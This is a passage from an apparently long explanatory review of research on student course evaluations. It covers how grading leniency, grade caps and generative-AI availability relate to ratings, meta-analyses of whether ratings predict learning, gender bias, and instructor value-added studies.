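Sylvia d'Apollonia and Philip Abrami, who wrote another article in the 1997 special section, also considered Greenwald too uncritical of the experiments. Greenwald summarizes their position as saying that there is little evidence of bias because few factors affect ratings and learning differently. By that standard, Powell's first experiment is evidence of bias, since strict grading raised learning and lowered ratings. Vasta and Sarmiento's experiment is also evidence of bias if its title, "Liberal grading improves evaluations but not performance," is a fair summary.

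Marsh and Roche had more confidence in two laboratory experiments that Abrami and three colleagues published in 1980. Students watched a videotaped lecture, rated the lecturer and took an exam. Two weeks later they received grades based on their actual performance, but the researchers varied the scale so that an average score earned some students a B, others a C-plus and the rest a C. The students then watched a similar lecture, rated it and took another test. The grading scale had no effect on what they learned and only weak, inconsistent effects on their ratings.

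These grades were more realistic than random ones, but Greenwald pointed out that the quiz did not count toward course grades and that students may not have held the lecturer on the tape responsible for the grading. Both the leniency and attribution explanations depend on students caring about the grade and connecting it with the person they are rating. The experiments are better evidence against the simpler idea that a good grade puts students in a good mood, which makes them kinder to whoever they are rating.

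Nimmer and Stone (1991), in *Effects of grading practices and time of rating on student ratings*, ran two further experiments, varying whether grading was strict or lenient and whether students gave their ratings after a lecture, an exam or getting the exam results. Grading affected ratings, and the size of the effect depended on when students gave them. Grading had no effect on learning.

### When colleges cap grades

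Studying rules that limit grades requires no deception, and the rules affect many instructors at once. In fall 2004 Wellesley College, a selective women's college, began capping average grades at 3.33, or a B-plus, in introductory and intermediate courses with at least ten students. Professors could exceed the cap if they wrote to the administration to explain why a class deserved higher grades.

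Butcher, McEwan and Weerapana (2014), in *The Effects of an Anti-Grade-Inflation Policy at Wellesley College*, used the fact that the rule affected only some departments. Economics, mathematics and most of the sciences already graded below the cap, while most of the humanities and the other social sciences had to bring their grades down. The researchers compared the changes in the two groups, a method economists call difference-in-differences. Anything that affected the whole college equally, such as a stronger entering class, drops out of the comparison. Their data ran from fall 1998 to spring 2008, excluding the 2003–04 academic year, when the faculty were debating the rule and grades had already started to fall.

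Grades in the capped departments fell by about 0.17 points on the 4-point scale relative to the other departments. Before the rule, 29 percent of grades in the capped departments were straight As, and the rule cut that share by about 14 percentage points. Professors mostly gave B-pluses and other Bs instead, and they gave no more grades of C-minus or below than before.

Students at Wellesley rate a professor by choosing "strongly recommend", "recommend", "neutral" or "do not recommend". Nearly all of them respond, because they must submit the form to see their grades promptly. On a scale of 1 to 4, average ratings in the capped departments fell by 0.11 from 3.41, with a margin of error of about 0.06. The share of students who strongly recommended their professors fell by 5 percentage points from 61 percent, and the share who did not recommend them rose from about 5 percent to slightly over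 7. Each additional year a professor had worked at Wellesley was associated with a rating about 0.009 higher, so the drop was about as large as the difference associated with twelve years' experience there.

The case for a causal effect is strong because the college, not the professors, decided that grades should fall, so the ratings cannot have dropped simply because worse teachers give worse grades. But the rule may also have lowered ratings in other ways. Professors may have set harder tests to spread out their grades. Students knew about the rule, and some may have marked professors down in protest. Any protest effect should fade as students who remember the old grades graduate.

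A change in who enrolled probably also made the drop look smaller than it was. Enrollment in the courses under the cap fell by about 19 percent relative to the other departments. The students who cared most about grades presumably left first, so those who stayed should have been more forgiving. Their test scores were no different from before, but test scores don't measure how much students care about grades.

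Wellesley's ratings are anonymous, so Butcher and her colleagues could not check whether the students whose grades fell most were the ones who lowered their ratings. That would have been a useful test because grades fell more for some groups than for others. In the capped departments, they fell by 0.36 points for Black students and by about 0.3 for students with the lowest verbal SAT scores.

Gorry (2017), in *The impact of grade ceilings on student grades and course evaluations*, found that a ceiling of 2.8 significantly lowered course ratings, while a ceiling of 3.2 had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. The lower ceiling reduced the number of As and Bs, increased the number of lower grades and led more students to withdraw. The higher one replaced As with Bs. Students who withdraw usually don't fill in evaluation forms and are probably less happy than those who stay,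 so the lower ceiling may have hurt students' opinions of their courses more than the ratings show.

The smaller effect of the 3.2 ceiling is consistent with the Wellesley result. A cap at about the same level there lowered ratings modestly, and an effect of that size could easily go undetected in a smaller dataset. The two studies suggest that students react mildly when As become Bs and more strongly when Bs become Cs.

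Johnson's master's report, *Exploiting a Grading Policy Shift as an Instrument* (2021), used suggested caps on average grades at Utah State University's business school to estimate how grades affect ratings. This method, instrumental variables, uses only the variation in grades that comes from the policy, so differences in teaching skill should not affect the result. Johnson also found that higher grades led to higher ratings, and concluded that this makes ratings a less useful guide.

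Utrecht University's *Differential grading standards* compares how teachers at a small liberal arts college graded their courses with how they scored admission interviews of applicants they had never taught. Teachers who graded leniently also scored applicants leniently, so leniency seems to be partly a personal habit. Lenient grading was also associated with higher course ratings, a lighter perceived workload and academically weaker students. These are only correlations, and an easygoing teacher may both grade generously and be pleasant to learn from.

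### Higher grades from AI

Grades can also rise without any change in an instructor's standards. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, students could have it write their essays or solve their problem sets. If this raised their grades, it might show whether students give higher ratings when their grades rise for reasons other than easier grading.

In *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University*, Zumel Dumlao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 138,386 students at an American university between 2016 and 2025. They used a language model to read 36,357 syllabi and work out how much of each course's final grade came from assignments students could do with AI out of the instructor's view. They compared courses that relied heavily on such assignments with courses that relied on closed-book exams and presentations, before and after ChatGPT's release.

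They found no reliable rise in grades in courses more exposed to AI. The estimated change was indistinguishable from zero if the effects of the pandemic's recent disruption had worn off, and a small rise if they had persisted. They could rule out an average effect larger than 0.11 grade points. Two other 2026 studies, of universities in Israel and Texas, found that grades rose in courses more exposed to AI, though in the Israeli case by only about 0.6 to 1.3 points out of 100.

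Course evaluations did not clearly change either. Students' reported understanding of the subject stayed the same under both assumptions about the pandemic. Changes in their reported interest and workload could not be distinguished from the pandemic's effects.

This is much weaker evidence about leniency than the grade caps provide, mainly because grades hardly moved. If ratings followed grades as closely as they did at Wellesley, a rise of 0.11 grade points would add only about 0.07 to a rating on a 4-point scale. AI could also affect evaluations in ways other than through grades, since students who hand their assignments to a chatbot may work less, learn less and talk less with classmates. Instructors also responded by moving back toward their pre-pandemic kinds of assessment. And answers to questions about understanding, interest and workload are not ratings of the instructor.

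### How large the effect is, and when it appears

The best estimate of the effect's size comes from Wellesley. Dividing the drop in ratings by the drop in grades gives about 0.06 rating points for each tenth of a grade point. Most instructors would notice the 0.11-point loss that the cap caused, but it would decide few careers. If class averages in a department have a standard deviation of 0.4, a loss of that size would move an instructor from the 50th percentile to about the 39th.

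An instructor who changed standards alone might see a larger effect. Greenwald and Gillmore found that ratings follow how a grade compares with a student's usual grades, and a single strict professor in a generous department would stand out more than one of many under the same cap. Students at Wellesley could also blame the college for their lower grades. This is a guess, since none of the policy studies isolates an instructor who acts alone.

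The policies also all lowered grades. Worthington and Wong's results suggest that students who lose an A may react more than students who gain one, and in departments where most students already get an A or A-minus, instructors have little room to grade more generously. The best experimental evidence that lenient grading raises ratings comes from Powell, whose lenient section gave higher ratings than the moderate one, but that experiment had only one section for each standard.

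For easier grading to raise ratings, students also need some idea of their grade when they fill in the form. Lin, in *A Closer Look at the Relationship between Grades and Teacher Evaluation*, compared a group that took a midterm, and so knew roughly how it was doing, with a group that didn't. Grades were significantly associated with ratings only in the group with the midterm. A midterm also shows students how much they have learned, so this doesn't prove that they were rewarding instructors for good grades. But it suggests that generous marks early in the term would raise an instructor's ratings more than a generous final grade, which usually arrives after the forms are in.

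Students' ratings also change when their expected grades change during a course. Stroebe describes a 1975 study by Anderson and colleagues that asked students for their expected grades and ratings in the first class session and again in the last, before the final exam. Students whose expectations had risen gave higher ratings the second time, and those whose expectations had fallen gave substantially lower ones. Clayson and colleagues found the same in 2006 among 499 business students surveyed in weeks 10 and 16. Students rated the same instructor both times, so differences between instructors cannot explain the pattern. But a student who loses interest in a course may stop working, expect a worse grade and rate the course lower, even if the expected grade itself does not affect the rating.

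Strict grading may lower ratings less when students see the instructor's classroom practices as fair. *Fair classroom practices disarm threat of evaluation retaliation against teachers* (McMurray, 2018) reports that researchers at Washington State University found instructors can stop worrying about revenge for low grades as long as students see their practices as fair. This would help explain why arbitrary grades lowered ratings in the experiments. Instructors only partly control whether they are seen as fair, though, because students disappointed by a grade may decide that the grading was unfair.

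## Do students learn more from highly rated instructors?

For about three decades, most specialists said yes, citing a 1981 meta-analysis that found a moderate correlation between instructors' ratings and their students' scores on a common exam. Researchers have since added larger studies and allowed for the unreliability of small ones, and they now estimate a correlation close to zero, though a weak positive link remains possible.

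### The multisection design

Universities often split a large introductory course into parallel sections with different instructors. Researchers can compare these sections in what they call a multisection study.

Uttl and colleagues describe the ideal study of this question. The university assigns students to sections at random, so that no section starts out with more able or motivated students. Each section has a different instructor, but all follow the same outline. Near the end of the term, every student fills in the same rating form and then takes the same final exam. The researchers average the ratings and the exam scores within each section and calculate the correlation between the two averages across sections. If students learn more from highly rated instructors, sections with higher ratings should have higher exam averages.

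Critics and defenders of ratings agree that this design is the best test available. In 1990, Philip Abrami, Sylvia d'Apollonia and Peter Cohen, who defended ratings, called it "the strongest design" for finding out how well ratings predict the learning that teachers produce. It removes the differences in subject, difficulty and exams that make other comparisons between classes hard to interpret.

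In nearly all of these studies, students were not randomly assigned to sections. If conscientious students hear that an instructor is good and sign up early, that section may do better on the exam and give higher ratings whatever the instructor does. Some researchers therefore use students' earlier grades or a pretest to predict each exam score, and count only the difference between the predicted and actual scores. A student whose record predicts a 72 and who scores a 78 adds six points to the section's total. Controlling for prior ability in this way greatly affects the results.

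The sample size of a multisection study is its number of sections. A study of ten sections with 30 students each has 300 students but only ten pairs of averages to correlate.

### Cohen's correlation of .43

In 1981 Peter Cohen published an analysis that pooled 68 multisection studies from 41 articles and reports. Students' achievement had an average correlation of .43 with their overall ratings of the instructor and .47 with their overall ratings of the course. Cohen concluded that students "do a pretty good job of distinguishing among teachers" by how much they have learned. In 1989 Kenneth Feldman used Cohen's sources to examine 31 separate aspects of teaching. The highest correlation with achievement was .57, for preparation and organization.

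If section ratings and exam averages have a correlation of .43 and both follow a bell curve, the higher-rated of two randomly chosen sections of a course will also have the higher exam average about 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A committee could learn something from such ratings, but it would still put more than a third of pairs in the wrong order.

Cohen's article became the standard evidence for using ratings to judge teachers. It had 949 citations on Google Scholar when Uttl and colleagues examined it. Marsh wrote in 2007 that multisection studies supported the validity of ratings perhaps more than any other research on them. Stephen Benton and William Cashin made much the same claim in a 2012 summary for the IDEA Center, a nonprofit that sells a rating form. Handbooks for new professors presented the finding as fact.

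Some reviewers of Cohen's article worried that the results depended on how many sections each study had. Cohen dismissed the concern because the correlation between the number of sections and the result was only −.14, which was not statistically significant. But he also mentioned that the number of sections was significantly related to how far a result was from zero in either direction. More than a third of his studies had ten or fewer sections, and he gave each study the same weight, whether it had five sections or 75.

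### Why small studies mislead

When a study has few sections, chance alone can produce a large correlation. With ten sections, a correlation has to exceed .63 to be statistically significant at the usual .05 level. The cutoff is much lower for large studies.

| Number of sections | Smallest significant correlation |
|---|---|
| 5 | .88 |
| 10 | .63 |
| 20 | .44 |
| 30 | .36 |
| 100 | .20 |

Suppose that ratings and learning are unrelated, and 100 researchers each study ten sections. By chance, about five of them will find a correlation above .63 or below −.63. If journals print only significant positive results, readers will see two or three studies, all with correlations above .63. If each researcher had studied 100 sections, readers would again see two or three studies, but their correlations would be only a little above .20. The published results would show a strong relationship in small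 studies and a weak one in large studies, although the true correlation was zero in both.

Uttl and colleagues list eight studies with only five sections each, which found correlations between ratings and learning of −.80, −.15, .29, .60, .74, .80, .89 and .92. The −.80 and the .89, which Cohen recorded as .90, both come from studies of introductory psychology courses that A. W. Bendig published in 1953. It is hard to believe that students judged their teachers almost perfectly in one study and almost exactly backward in the other. When ratings and learning are unrelated, about one five-section study in ten will still have a correlation of .80 or stronger in either direction.

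The three largest studies in the list, by Weinberg and Hashimoto in 2007, covered economics courses with 190, 119 and 85 sections. Their correlations were .04, −.26 and −.09.

Chance can explain why the small studies disagree, but chance errors should cancel out in an average. The average is too high only if something favored positive results, and the studies do show signs of this. Six of the eight five-section correlations are positive, and in a statistical test of the whole collection, small studies tended to have higher correlations. Uttl and colleagues think the most likely reason is that journals preferred significant results. Journals cannot have applied this preference very strictly, since most of the correlations in Cohen's collection were not significant and a few strongly negative ones were also published. Small studies may also differ from large ones in other ways, such as their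 age or the courses they covered.

### The estimate shrinks

In *Student Evaluations Of Teaching*, Clayson (2009) pooled 42 studies from 17 articles. The average correlation between ratings and learning was .33 when every study counted equally, but it fell to .13 and was no longer statistically significant when larger studies counted for more. Clayson concluded that the average relationship is small and does not hold for all teachers, disciplines or levels of instruction, and that the more objectively researchers measure learning, the less it tends to be related to ratings.

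However, the .13 is a poor estimate because Clayson entered Cohen's meta-analysis as one study with 35 sections, when it covered 35 studies with hundreds of sections in total. Uttl and colleagues call the resulting figure meaningless. But they also misstate Clayson's conclusion when they say he found that ratings are not related to learning.

To recheck the earlier work, Uttl and colleagues obtained Cohen's dissertation on microfilm, because his article did not list the result of each study. They looked up how many sections each study had in the original reports. They also did their own search and found 97 multisection studies in 51 articles.

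They dealt with small-study effects in several ways. One was to look only at studies with at least 30 sections. Another was limit meta-analysis, which measures how results change as studies get larger and estimates the result of an infinitely large study. The table shows the results of both for the older collections and the new one. The weighted averages give larger studies more influence but allow the true correlation to differ from one course to another.

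| Collection | Every study equal | Weighted by size | 30 or more sections | Limit meta-analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's, 1981 | .43 | .38 | .27 | .27 |
| Feldman's, 1989 (preparation and organization) | .57 | .43 | .11 | .05 |
| Clayson's, 2009 | .33 | .29 | −.02 | .06 |
| New collection, 2017: all 97 studies | .28 | .23 | .10 | .12 |
| New collection, 2017: 34 studies with controls for prior ability | .25 | .16 | .08 | −.06 |

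After correction for small-study effects, the correlation in Cohen's own collection is .27, with a margin of error from .10 to .42. Small-study effects therefore explain only part of the fall from .43 to .12. Much of the rest comes from studies that Cohen didn't have, many of them larger and more recent. Stroebe points out that Cohen could have seen some of the decline himself, since he reported an average of .37 for studies with at least 20 sections.

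The title of Uttl and colleagues' article, "Student evaluation of teaching ratings and student learning are not related", is stronger than their result for all 97 studies. They estimated a correlation of .12 between ratings and learning, with a confidence interval of .03 to .21, which excludes zero. At that correlation, students would learn more in the higher-rated of two randomly chosen sections about 54 percent of the time.

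Their case for a correlation of zero rests on the 34 studies that controlled for prior ability. These deserve more weight because students chose their own sections in most of the research. Studies without the controls had an average correlation of .30, nearly twice the .16 in the table for studies with them. Part of the apparent link between ratings and learning seems to come from stronger students who both do well on exams and rate their instructors highly.

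But the estimate of −.06 is fairly uncertain. Its margin of error runs from −.17 to .07, so a correlation of .05 would fit the data. It also depends heavily on a few large studies. The 34 studies cover about 1,040 sections, and 394 of those come from Weinberg and Hashimoto's three economics courses. If ratings work differently in economics than in French or nursing, the average would be misleading for other subjects. Without a correction for small-study effects, the average for this group is .16, or .20 without two extreme negative results. The test for small-study effects in this group was significant only after Uttl and colleagues removed those two studies.

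None of these estimates supports the claim that students' ratings are a good guide to how much they learn. Whether one concludes that the relationship is weak or nonexistent depends on how much one trusts the controls for ability and the largest studies.

### Who did the research

Uttl, Cnudde and White (2019), in *Conflict of interest explains the size of student evaluation of teaching*, asked whether results depended on who did the research. Because the articles rarely declared conflicts of interest, two coders examined the researchers behind the same 97 studies, along with their other publications and CVs. The average correlation was .58 in the 15 studies with an author tied to an organization that sold rating forms, and .18 in the other 82.

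Correlations were smaller when the researchers' conflicts of interest were weaker. The average was .33 for the 24 studies by department chairs, deans and other administrators likely to evaluate faculty, and .25 for the 12 by members of units that ran evaluations. The 43 studies with no identifiable conflict averaged .06, which was not significantly different from zero.

All 15 studies with commercial ties come from three lead authors who have worked in this field for decades. John Centra, whose large studies found that expected grades had little effect on ratings, worked for the Educational Testing Service, which sold a rating form he had developed. Peter Frey founded a company to sell his form. Marsh was president of a company that sold a predecessor of the Students' Evaluation of Educational Quality.

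The 15 studies were also old and mostly small, and either fact could explain their high correlations without any influence from money. All of them appeared before 1981, and half had eight sections or fewer. Across the whole collection, correlations averaged .31 in studies from before 1981 and .06 in later ones. Uttl and colleagues compared the groups on one factor at a time, so their analysis cannot separate the effect of commercial ties from those of size and date.

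Their published list allows a rough check. Among studies that appeared before 1981 and had no more than 13 sections, the 12 with commercial ties have an average correlation of .61, and the 24 without have an average of .22. Eight of the 24 had negative correlations, but none of the 12 did. Size and date therefore probably don't fully explain the gap. But Centra and Frey did all 12 of the studies with commercial ties, so those results are not independent. A professionally developed form may also measure teaching better than one a department writes itself.

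Researchers' interests could have affected the results without any dishonesty. Stroebe suggests that people check findings less carefully when they like them. Someone who sells a rating form and finds a correlation of −.20 in eight sections may reasonably blame the small sample and leave the study unpublished, yet publish a correlation of .70 from a sample of the same size.

The coding counted an interest only when a researcher stood to benefit from finding that ratings work. Professors who study ratings also receive them, and some may be glad to find that the scores mean little. Nobody has coded the studies for the opposite interest.

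### A French university with compulsory ratings

Stroebe searched two large databases in 2020 and found only one multisection study published since Uttl and colleagues finished their search. In *Student evaluations of teaching (mostly) do not measure teaching effectiveness*, Boring, Ottoboni and Stark (2016) studied 23,001 ratings of 379 instructors by 4,423 first-year students at a French university between 2008 and 2013.

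The university unintentionally ran something close to the ideal study. All first-year students took the same six courses, in history, macroeconomics, microeconomics, political institutions, political science and sociology. In each course a professor lectured to about 900 students, who also met in sections of 10 to 24 with their own instructors. Students signed up for sections in bundles of three courses and could not pick individual instructors, so they were assigned to instructors almost at random. Ratings were compulsory and nearly everyone responded, so the responses did not come only from the happiest and angriest students.

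This study is especially useful because it includes both interim grades and final exam scores. Section instructors gave the interim grades, which students knew when they filled in the evaluation forms. The course professor wrote the final exam, and the graders did not know whose papers they were reading. Boring and colleagues left the political institutions course out of their analysis of exam scores because its final was oral.

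The researchers calculated the correlation between average ratings and average exam scores separately for each course in each year, then averaged the 21 correlations. To test whether this average could be due to chance, they shuffled the exam averages among sections of the same course and year 100,000 times and counted how often the shuffled data produced an average correlation at least as high as the real one. This test does not assume that the data follow a bell curve.

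The average correlation between instructor ratings and exam scores was .04. Shuffling the data produced a correlation at least that large about 9 percent of the time, so the result falls short of the usual standard for significance. History was the exception, with a correlation of .16, which would rarely arise by chance. In the other four courses, the correlation ranged from −.03 to .06.

Ratings correlated more strongly with the instructors' own interim grades than with scores on the anonymous exam. The correlation between a section's average interim grade and its average rating was .16 overall, .32 in history and .24 in sociology, and it was significant in every course except political institutions. If good teaching produced both the grades and the ratings, one would expect ratings to be about as closely related to the exam as to the interim grades. The difference is correlational evidence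 for the leniency explanation, though interim grades may also reflect section work that the exam did not cover.

### Women got lower ratings

Men received higher average ratings than women in all six courses. The overall correlation between being male and being rated highly was .09, which chance would almost never produce. It corresponds to a gap of about a fifth of a standard deviation between male and female instructors' section averages, though Boring and colleagues call the bias large. If those averages have a standard deviation of 0.4 points, the gap is 0.08 points. That could matter to an instructor near a cutoff, and it would recur every term.

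Male instructors received higher ratings, but their students did slightly worse on the final exam than students of female instructors. A difference that large would arise by chance about 7 percent of the time. The exam results give no evidence that the men taught better. Male students accounted for most of the gap in ratings, though they did no better on the exam with male instructors. In history, they rated male instructors higher and did significantly worse with them.

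Students might still prefer something about the way men taught, so Boring and colleagues reanalyzed an experiment by MacNell, Driscoll and Hunt in an online course at an American university. Two teaching assistants, a man and a woman, each taught one section under their own name and one under the other's. Students interacted with them only on discussion boards. The assistants returned assignments at the same time in every section, yet students who thought their assistant was a man rated promptness 0.80 points higher on a 5-point scale. They also gave the supposed man 0.76 points more for fairness and 0.47 more overall, although the overall difference could easily be due to chance.

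Only 43 students filled in the form, so these figures are very uncertain. In the American course, female students favored the instructor they believed was a man, while in France it was mainly male students who favored men. Boring and colleagues infer that gender bias varies too much for a university to correct ratings for it. The difference may also be due to chance, because one of the two samples was so small.

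Benton and Li (2019), in *Judging the Credibility of Quantitative Student Ratings of Instruction Research*, object that the assistants knew about the experiment. The assistants could have written more warmly or replied faster under one name than the other without noticing. The experimenters could have checked for this by analyzing the discussion boards, but didn't. The criticism is fair for the questions about praise and enthusiasm, but less convincing for promptness, since the assignments were returned at the same time.

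### Noisy exams

Benton and Li work for the IDEA Center, so they have an interest in the answer too. They criticize individual studies and do not discuss the 2017 meta-analysis. Their main complaint about the French study is that Boring and colleagues gave no evidence that the rating form or the final exam was reliable or valid. Boring and colleagues' article does not list the questions on the form.

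An unreliable exam would weaken any correlation with ratings, and the effect could be large in small sections. Suppose an instructor one standard deviation better than average raises exam scores by 0.1 standard deviations among students. In a section of 17, chance differences in which students enroll move the average by about 1/√17, or 0.24 standard deviations. Instructors then account for 0.1²/(0.1² + 0.24²), or roughly 15 percent, of the variation between sections, so even a perfect measure of teaching would correlate with exam averages at only about .38.

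On these assumptions, the correlation of .04 that Boring and colleagues found implies a correlation of about .10 between ratings and what instructors actually contribute. The data are also consistent with a correlation as high as about .25. If instructors affected exam scores twice as much as assumed, the correction would be smaller and the estimate would be about .06.

Defenders of student ratings have corrected for noise in the exams before. In 1999 Abrami and d'Apollonia put the corrected correlation from multisection studies at .47, but they started from the older, higher averages. The correction multiplies the original correlation, so it could raise .12 to something like .25 but would leave zero unchanged. If the correlation is zero, as the studies with ability controls suggest, then noise in the exams isn't hiding a link between ratings and learning.

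The same problem weakens one of Boring and colleagues' comparisons. They conclude that ratings respond more to gender and expected grades than to effective teaching, partly because ratings correlate at .09 with gender and .16 with expected grades, but .04 with a section's exam average. The exam average is a very rough measure of an instructor's teaching, while gender is measured exactly. That difference in precision alone could explain some of the gap between .09 and .04.

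Teaching quality may also vary too little in these courses for ratings to identify the better instructors. Multisection courses share an outline and an exam, and in France students heard the same lectures whichever section they were in. Teaching quality can vary more when instructors design an entire seminar, so ratings might track learning better there. A multisection study can't test this, because a seminar has no parallel sections to compare.

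### What a final exam leaves out

Students may also gain things from good teachers that a common final doesn't measure, such as an interest in the subject or the ability to argue a case. *Tools for Teaching*, a 2009 handbook for instructors, says that students of highly rated teachers are more likely to pursue the subject afterward. If ratings reflect such gains, a weak correlation with exam scores is not a reason to ignore the ratings.

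This is reasonable, but for decades defenders presented the exam results as their best evidence that students could recognize good teaching. If exams miss what ratings measure, the .43 correlation was never good evidence for ratings, and defenders need some other measure to show that students learn more from highly rated instructors.

Abrami and d'Apollonia offered a different defense in 1999, arguing that academic standards can be too high for students as well as too low, that good teaching means finding the balance, and that ratings help identify the instructors who find it. On this view, a strict grader with low ratings may have set the wrong standard. Uttl and colleagues reply that judging instructors this way lets students decide how much they ought to learn. If the standard students like is too low for the next course, an instructor has to choose between good ratings and well-prepared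 students. Whether that conflict exists depends on how students do in later courses, and some large studies have found that students of highly rated instructors do worse in them.

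## How do highly rated instructors' students do later?

If students learn more from highly rated instructors, they should do better in later courses and perhaps earn more after college. Economists have tracked these outcomes at several universities and found, at best, a small advantage for students of highly rated instructors. At some universities, those students did worse.

### Measuring what an instructor adds

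These studies estimate an instructor's value-added, which is how much the instructor changes students' later grades, test scores or earnings relative to those of similar students taught by others. Researchers predict each student's results from earlier grades, entrance exam scores and classmates' ability, then average the gaps between actual and predicted results for each instructor. If 60 statistics students have a predicted average GPA of 3.0 next semester and they average 3.1, their instructor's raw value-added is 0.1. Chance can produce a gap like that, so researchers usually shrink each estimate toward zero, and shrink it more for instructors with fewer students.

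Students' results in later courses have an advantage over grades in the instructor's own course. The instructor cannot raise those results just by grading generously, because someone else usually teaches and grades the later courses.

Predictions of how students will do later only account for what is on record. *Instructor Value-Added in Post-Secondary Education* (Warnick, Light and Yim, 2025) gives the example of an organic chemistry course taken by future doctors and future chemists. The future doctors need a high grade for medical school and may look for an instructor who gives high grades, while the future chemists may want the one who teaches the most chemistry. If the doctors go on to earn more, their instructor will seem to have raised their earnings. Researchers who study schools can often solve this problem by controlling for pupils' earlier test scores, partly because schools assign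 most pupils to teachers. College students choose their instructors, for reasons that may also affect how they do later.

Random assignment solves the problem, but few universities use it, so much of the evidence comes from unusual places.

### Calculus at the Air Force Academy

Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, studied 10,534 students who attended the United States Air Force Academy between 2000 and 2007. Students there take about 30 core courses, and the registrar assigns them to sections at random after spreading women and recruited athletes evenly. Those who had a bad calculus professor must still take the physics, statistics and engineering courses that build on calculus.

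Professors could not grade introductory calculus leniently. They all used the same syllabus and exams and set no quizzes or assignments of their own. They divided the marking by question, so one professor graded the first question for every student and another graded the second.

A calculus professor one standard deviation better than average raised students' calculus scores by about 0.05 standard deviations. Professors' effects on scores in follow-on courses were about the same size, but the professors who raised calculus scores the most were often not the ones who raised later scores the most. Student ratings had a rank correlation of .36 with professors' effects on calculus scores and −.31 with their effects on follow-on scores. A correlation of −.31 means that the higher-rated of two professors would have prepared students better for later courses only about 40 percent of the time.

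Students also misjudged their own learning. Professors whose students rated their own learning higher had higher value-added in calculus but lower value-added in follow-on courses. The professor with the worst results in follow-on courses ranked sixth in ratings and seventh in calculus value-added.

The calculus professors had no control over grades, so the result can't support Stroebe's argument that students give higher ratings to lenient graders. It fits a broader version, in which students reward instructors who help them get good grades by any means. Students of professors with more than three years' experience did worse in calculus and better later. Professors saw the exam in advance, and Carrell and West suggest that less experienced ones may have taught closely to it while more experienced ones covered the subject more broadly. They also suggest that students with disappointing calculus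 grades may have worked harder afterward to compensate. They call these explanations speculation.

The negative correlation between the two kinds of value-added is also less certain than it looks. Professors' rankings on the two had a correlation of −.68, but the statistical model behind the rankings implies only about −.15, with a margin of error that includes positive values, so the rankings probably exaggerate how far the two kinds of teaching conflict. They cover only about 90 calculus professors, so the link between ratings and later results could also be weaker than −.31.

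### Easy graders at the Naval Academy

Instructors at the United States Naval Academy control part of their students' grades, so researchers there could study leniency directly. *Fear and Loathing in the Classroom* (Insler, McQuoid and colleagues, 2021) uses the grades of all students between 1997 and 2017. The academy assigns first-semester students to instructors and doesn't let them switch. In the second semester, students can rank possible schedules, but the system doesn't show who is teaching.

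In calculus, chemistry and physics, a coordinator writes the final exam and a committee grades it. The exam typically counts for 30 percent of the course grade, and instructors have some control over the rest. Insler and colleagues estimated how much each instructor raised students' exam scores and, separately, their course grades. If two instructors' students do equally well on the exam but one instructor's students get higher course grades, that instructor is probably the easier grader.

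Students did better in the next course if their first instructor raised exam scores, and worse if that instructor gave high course grades relative to exam scores. A first instructor who was one standard deviation more generous lowered students' grades in the next course by 0.08 in the sciences and 0.14 in history and political science. The science figure is more reliable because instructors in history and political science also controlled the final exam, and the exam and grade measures there had a correlation of .85, so they are hard to tell apart.

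Insler and colleagues then looked up the instructors on RateMyProfessors, a public website where students rate instructors for overall quality and difficulty. Of 686 instructors, 321 had profiles, with an average of 13 ratings each. Students of instructors with higher overall ratings did worse in the next course. But when they compared instructors with the same difficulty rating, students of the higher-rated ones did better. The difficulty rating had about four times as large an effect as the overall rating, and students of instructors rated more difficult did better later.

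Students seem to recognize something about good teaching but also mark instructors down for being demanding. Ratings posted voluntarily on a website may differ from those on official forms. Students of instructors in the bottom quarter for overall ratings did worst later, but students of those in the top quarter also did worse than students of the middle half. Very low ratings may therefore be better evidence of poor teaching than very high ratings are of good teaching.

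### Italy, Ohio, Phoenix and Canada

Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari (*Evaluating Students' Evaluations of Professors*, 2014) studied Bocconi University in Milan, which assigned students to teachers at random and used common exam questions. They found that teachers whose students did better in later courses got worse ratings, and teachers who gave higher grades got better ones. Teachers' effects on student achievement varied by about 0.05 standard deviations, about as much as at the Air Force Academy. The teachers who improved later grades were only somewhat more likely to improve students' job prospects.

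In *Evaluating Teaching in Higher Education*, Weinberg, Hashimoto and Fleisher (2009) used later grades to measure learning in economics courses at Ohio State University. Ratings rose with students' current grades, but once the researchers controlled for current grades, ratings were unrelated to later grades. They attributed this partly to students not knowing how much they had learned.

The University of Phoenix, a large for-profit university, is a very different setting. Most of its instructors work part time, admission is not selective, and bachelor's students must pass two five-week algebra courses. In *Measuring Instructor Effectiveness in Higher Education*, De Vlieger, Jacob and Stange (2019) compared more than 2,000 instructors and judged that sorting of students among them was negligible online and very small in person. An instructor one standard deviation better than average raised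 grades by 0.30 standard deviations in the first course and 0.20 in the second, several times the effects at the Air Force Academy. Instructors who raised grades more in one course also tended to raise them more in the other.

Student ratings had little correlation with instructors' effects on how students performed in the later course. Education Next's *First-of-its-kind study measures college instructor quality* reports that students of more effective instructors were more likely to take the second course and earned more credits over the next six months. The University of Phoenix evaluated its instructors mainly by student ratings, so it had little way to identify those who helped students most.

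The result most favorable to ratings comes from large first-year courses at a Canadian university. In *Professor Qualities and Student Achievement*, Hoffmann and Oreopoulos found that students were 1.3 percentage points less likely to drop a course when its instructor's rating was one standard deviation higher. They also earned grades half a point higher in the course and later took about 4 percent more courses in the same subject. Persuading students to continue in a subject is valuable, and an exam wouldn't measure it. But lenient grading could also raise grades in the course and persuade students to continue.

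### A method that needs only transcripts

Warnick and colleagues developed a way to estimate value-added at universities where students choose their instructors. It uses transcripts, which every university keeps. They reasoned that students reveal their plans through the courses they take.

For each course and semester, a computer groups students who have taken, and are currently taking, similar courses. The researchers then compare students in the same group who have different instructors. At Texas A&M University, one organic chemistry group had taken engineering mathematics and biomedical engineering, while another had taken health courses and the psychology and sociology courses recommended for the medical school entrance exam. At Purdue University, a third-semester calculus course had a computer science group and an engineering group with nearly identical grades. Controlling only for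 grades would not have distinguished these two groups, although they tended to choose different instructors.

The method assumes that students with similar histories don't choose instructors for reasons that also affect their later success. This could easily be wrong. For example, an ambitious premed student might pick a stricter professor than a less ambitious one with the same transcript would.

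Since fall 2018, Purdue students have submitted ranked lists of the courses they want, and an algorithm has broken ties at random. Students with similar lists therefore have similar chances of getting each instructor, whatever their ambitions. Comparing those students gives a benchmark that doesn't depend on course histories.

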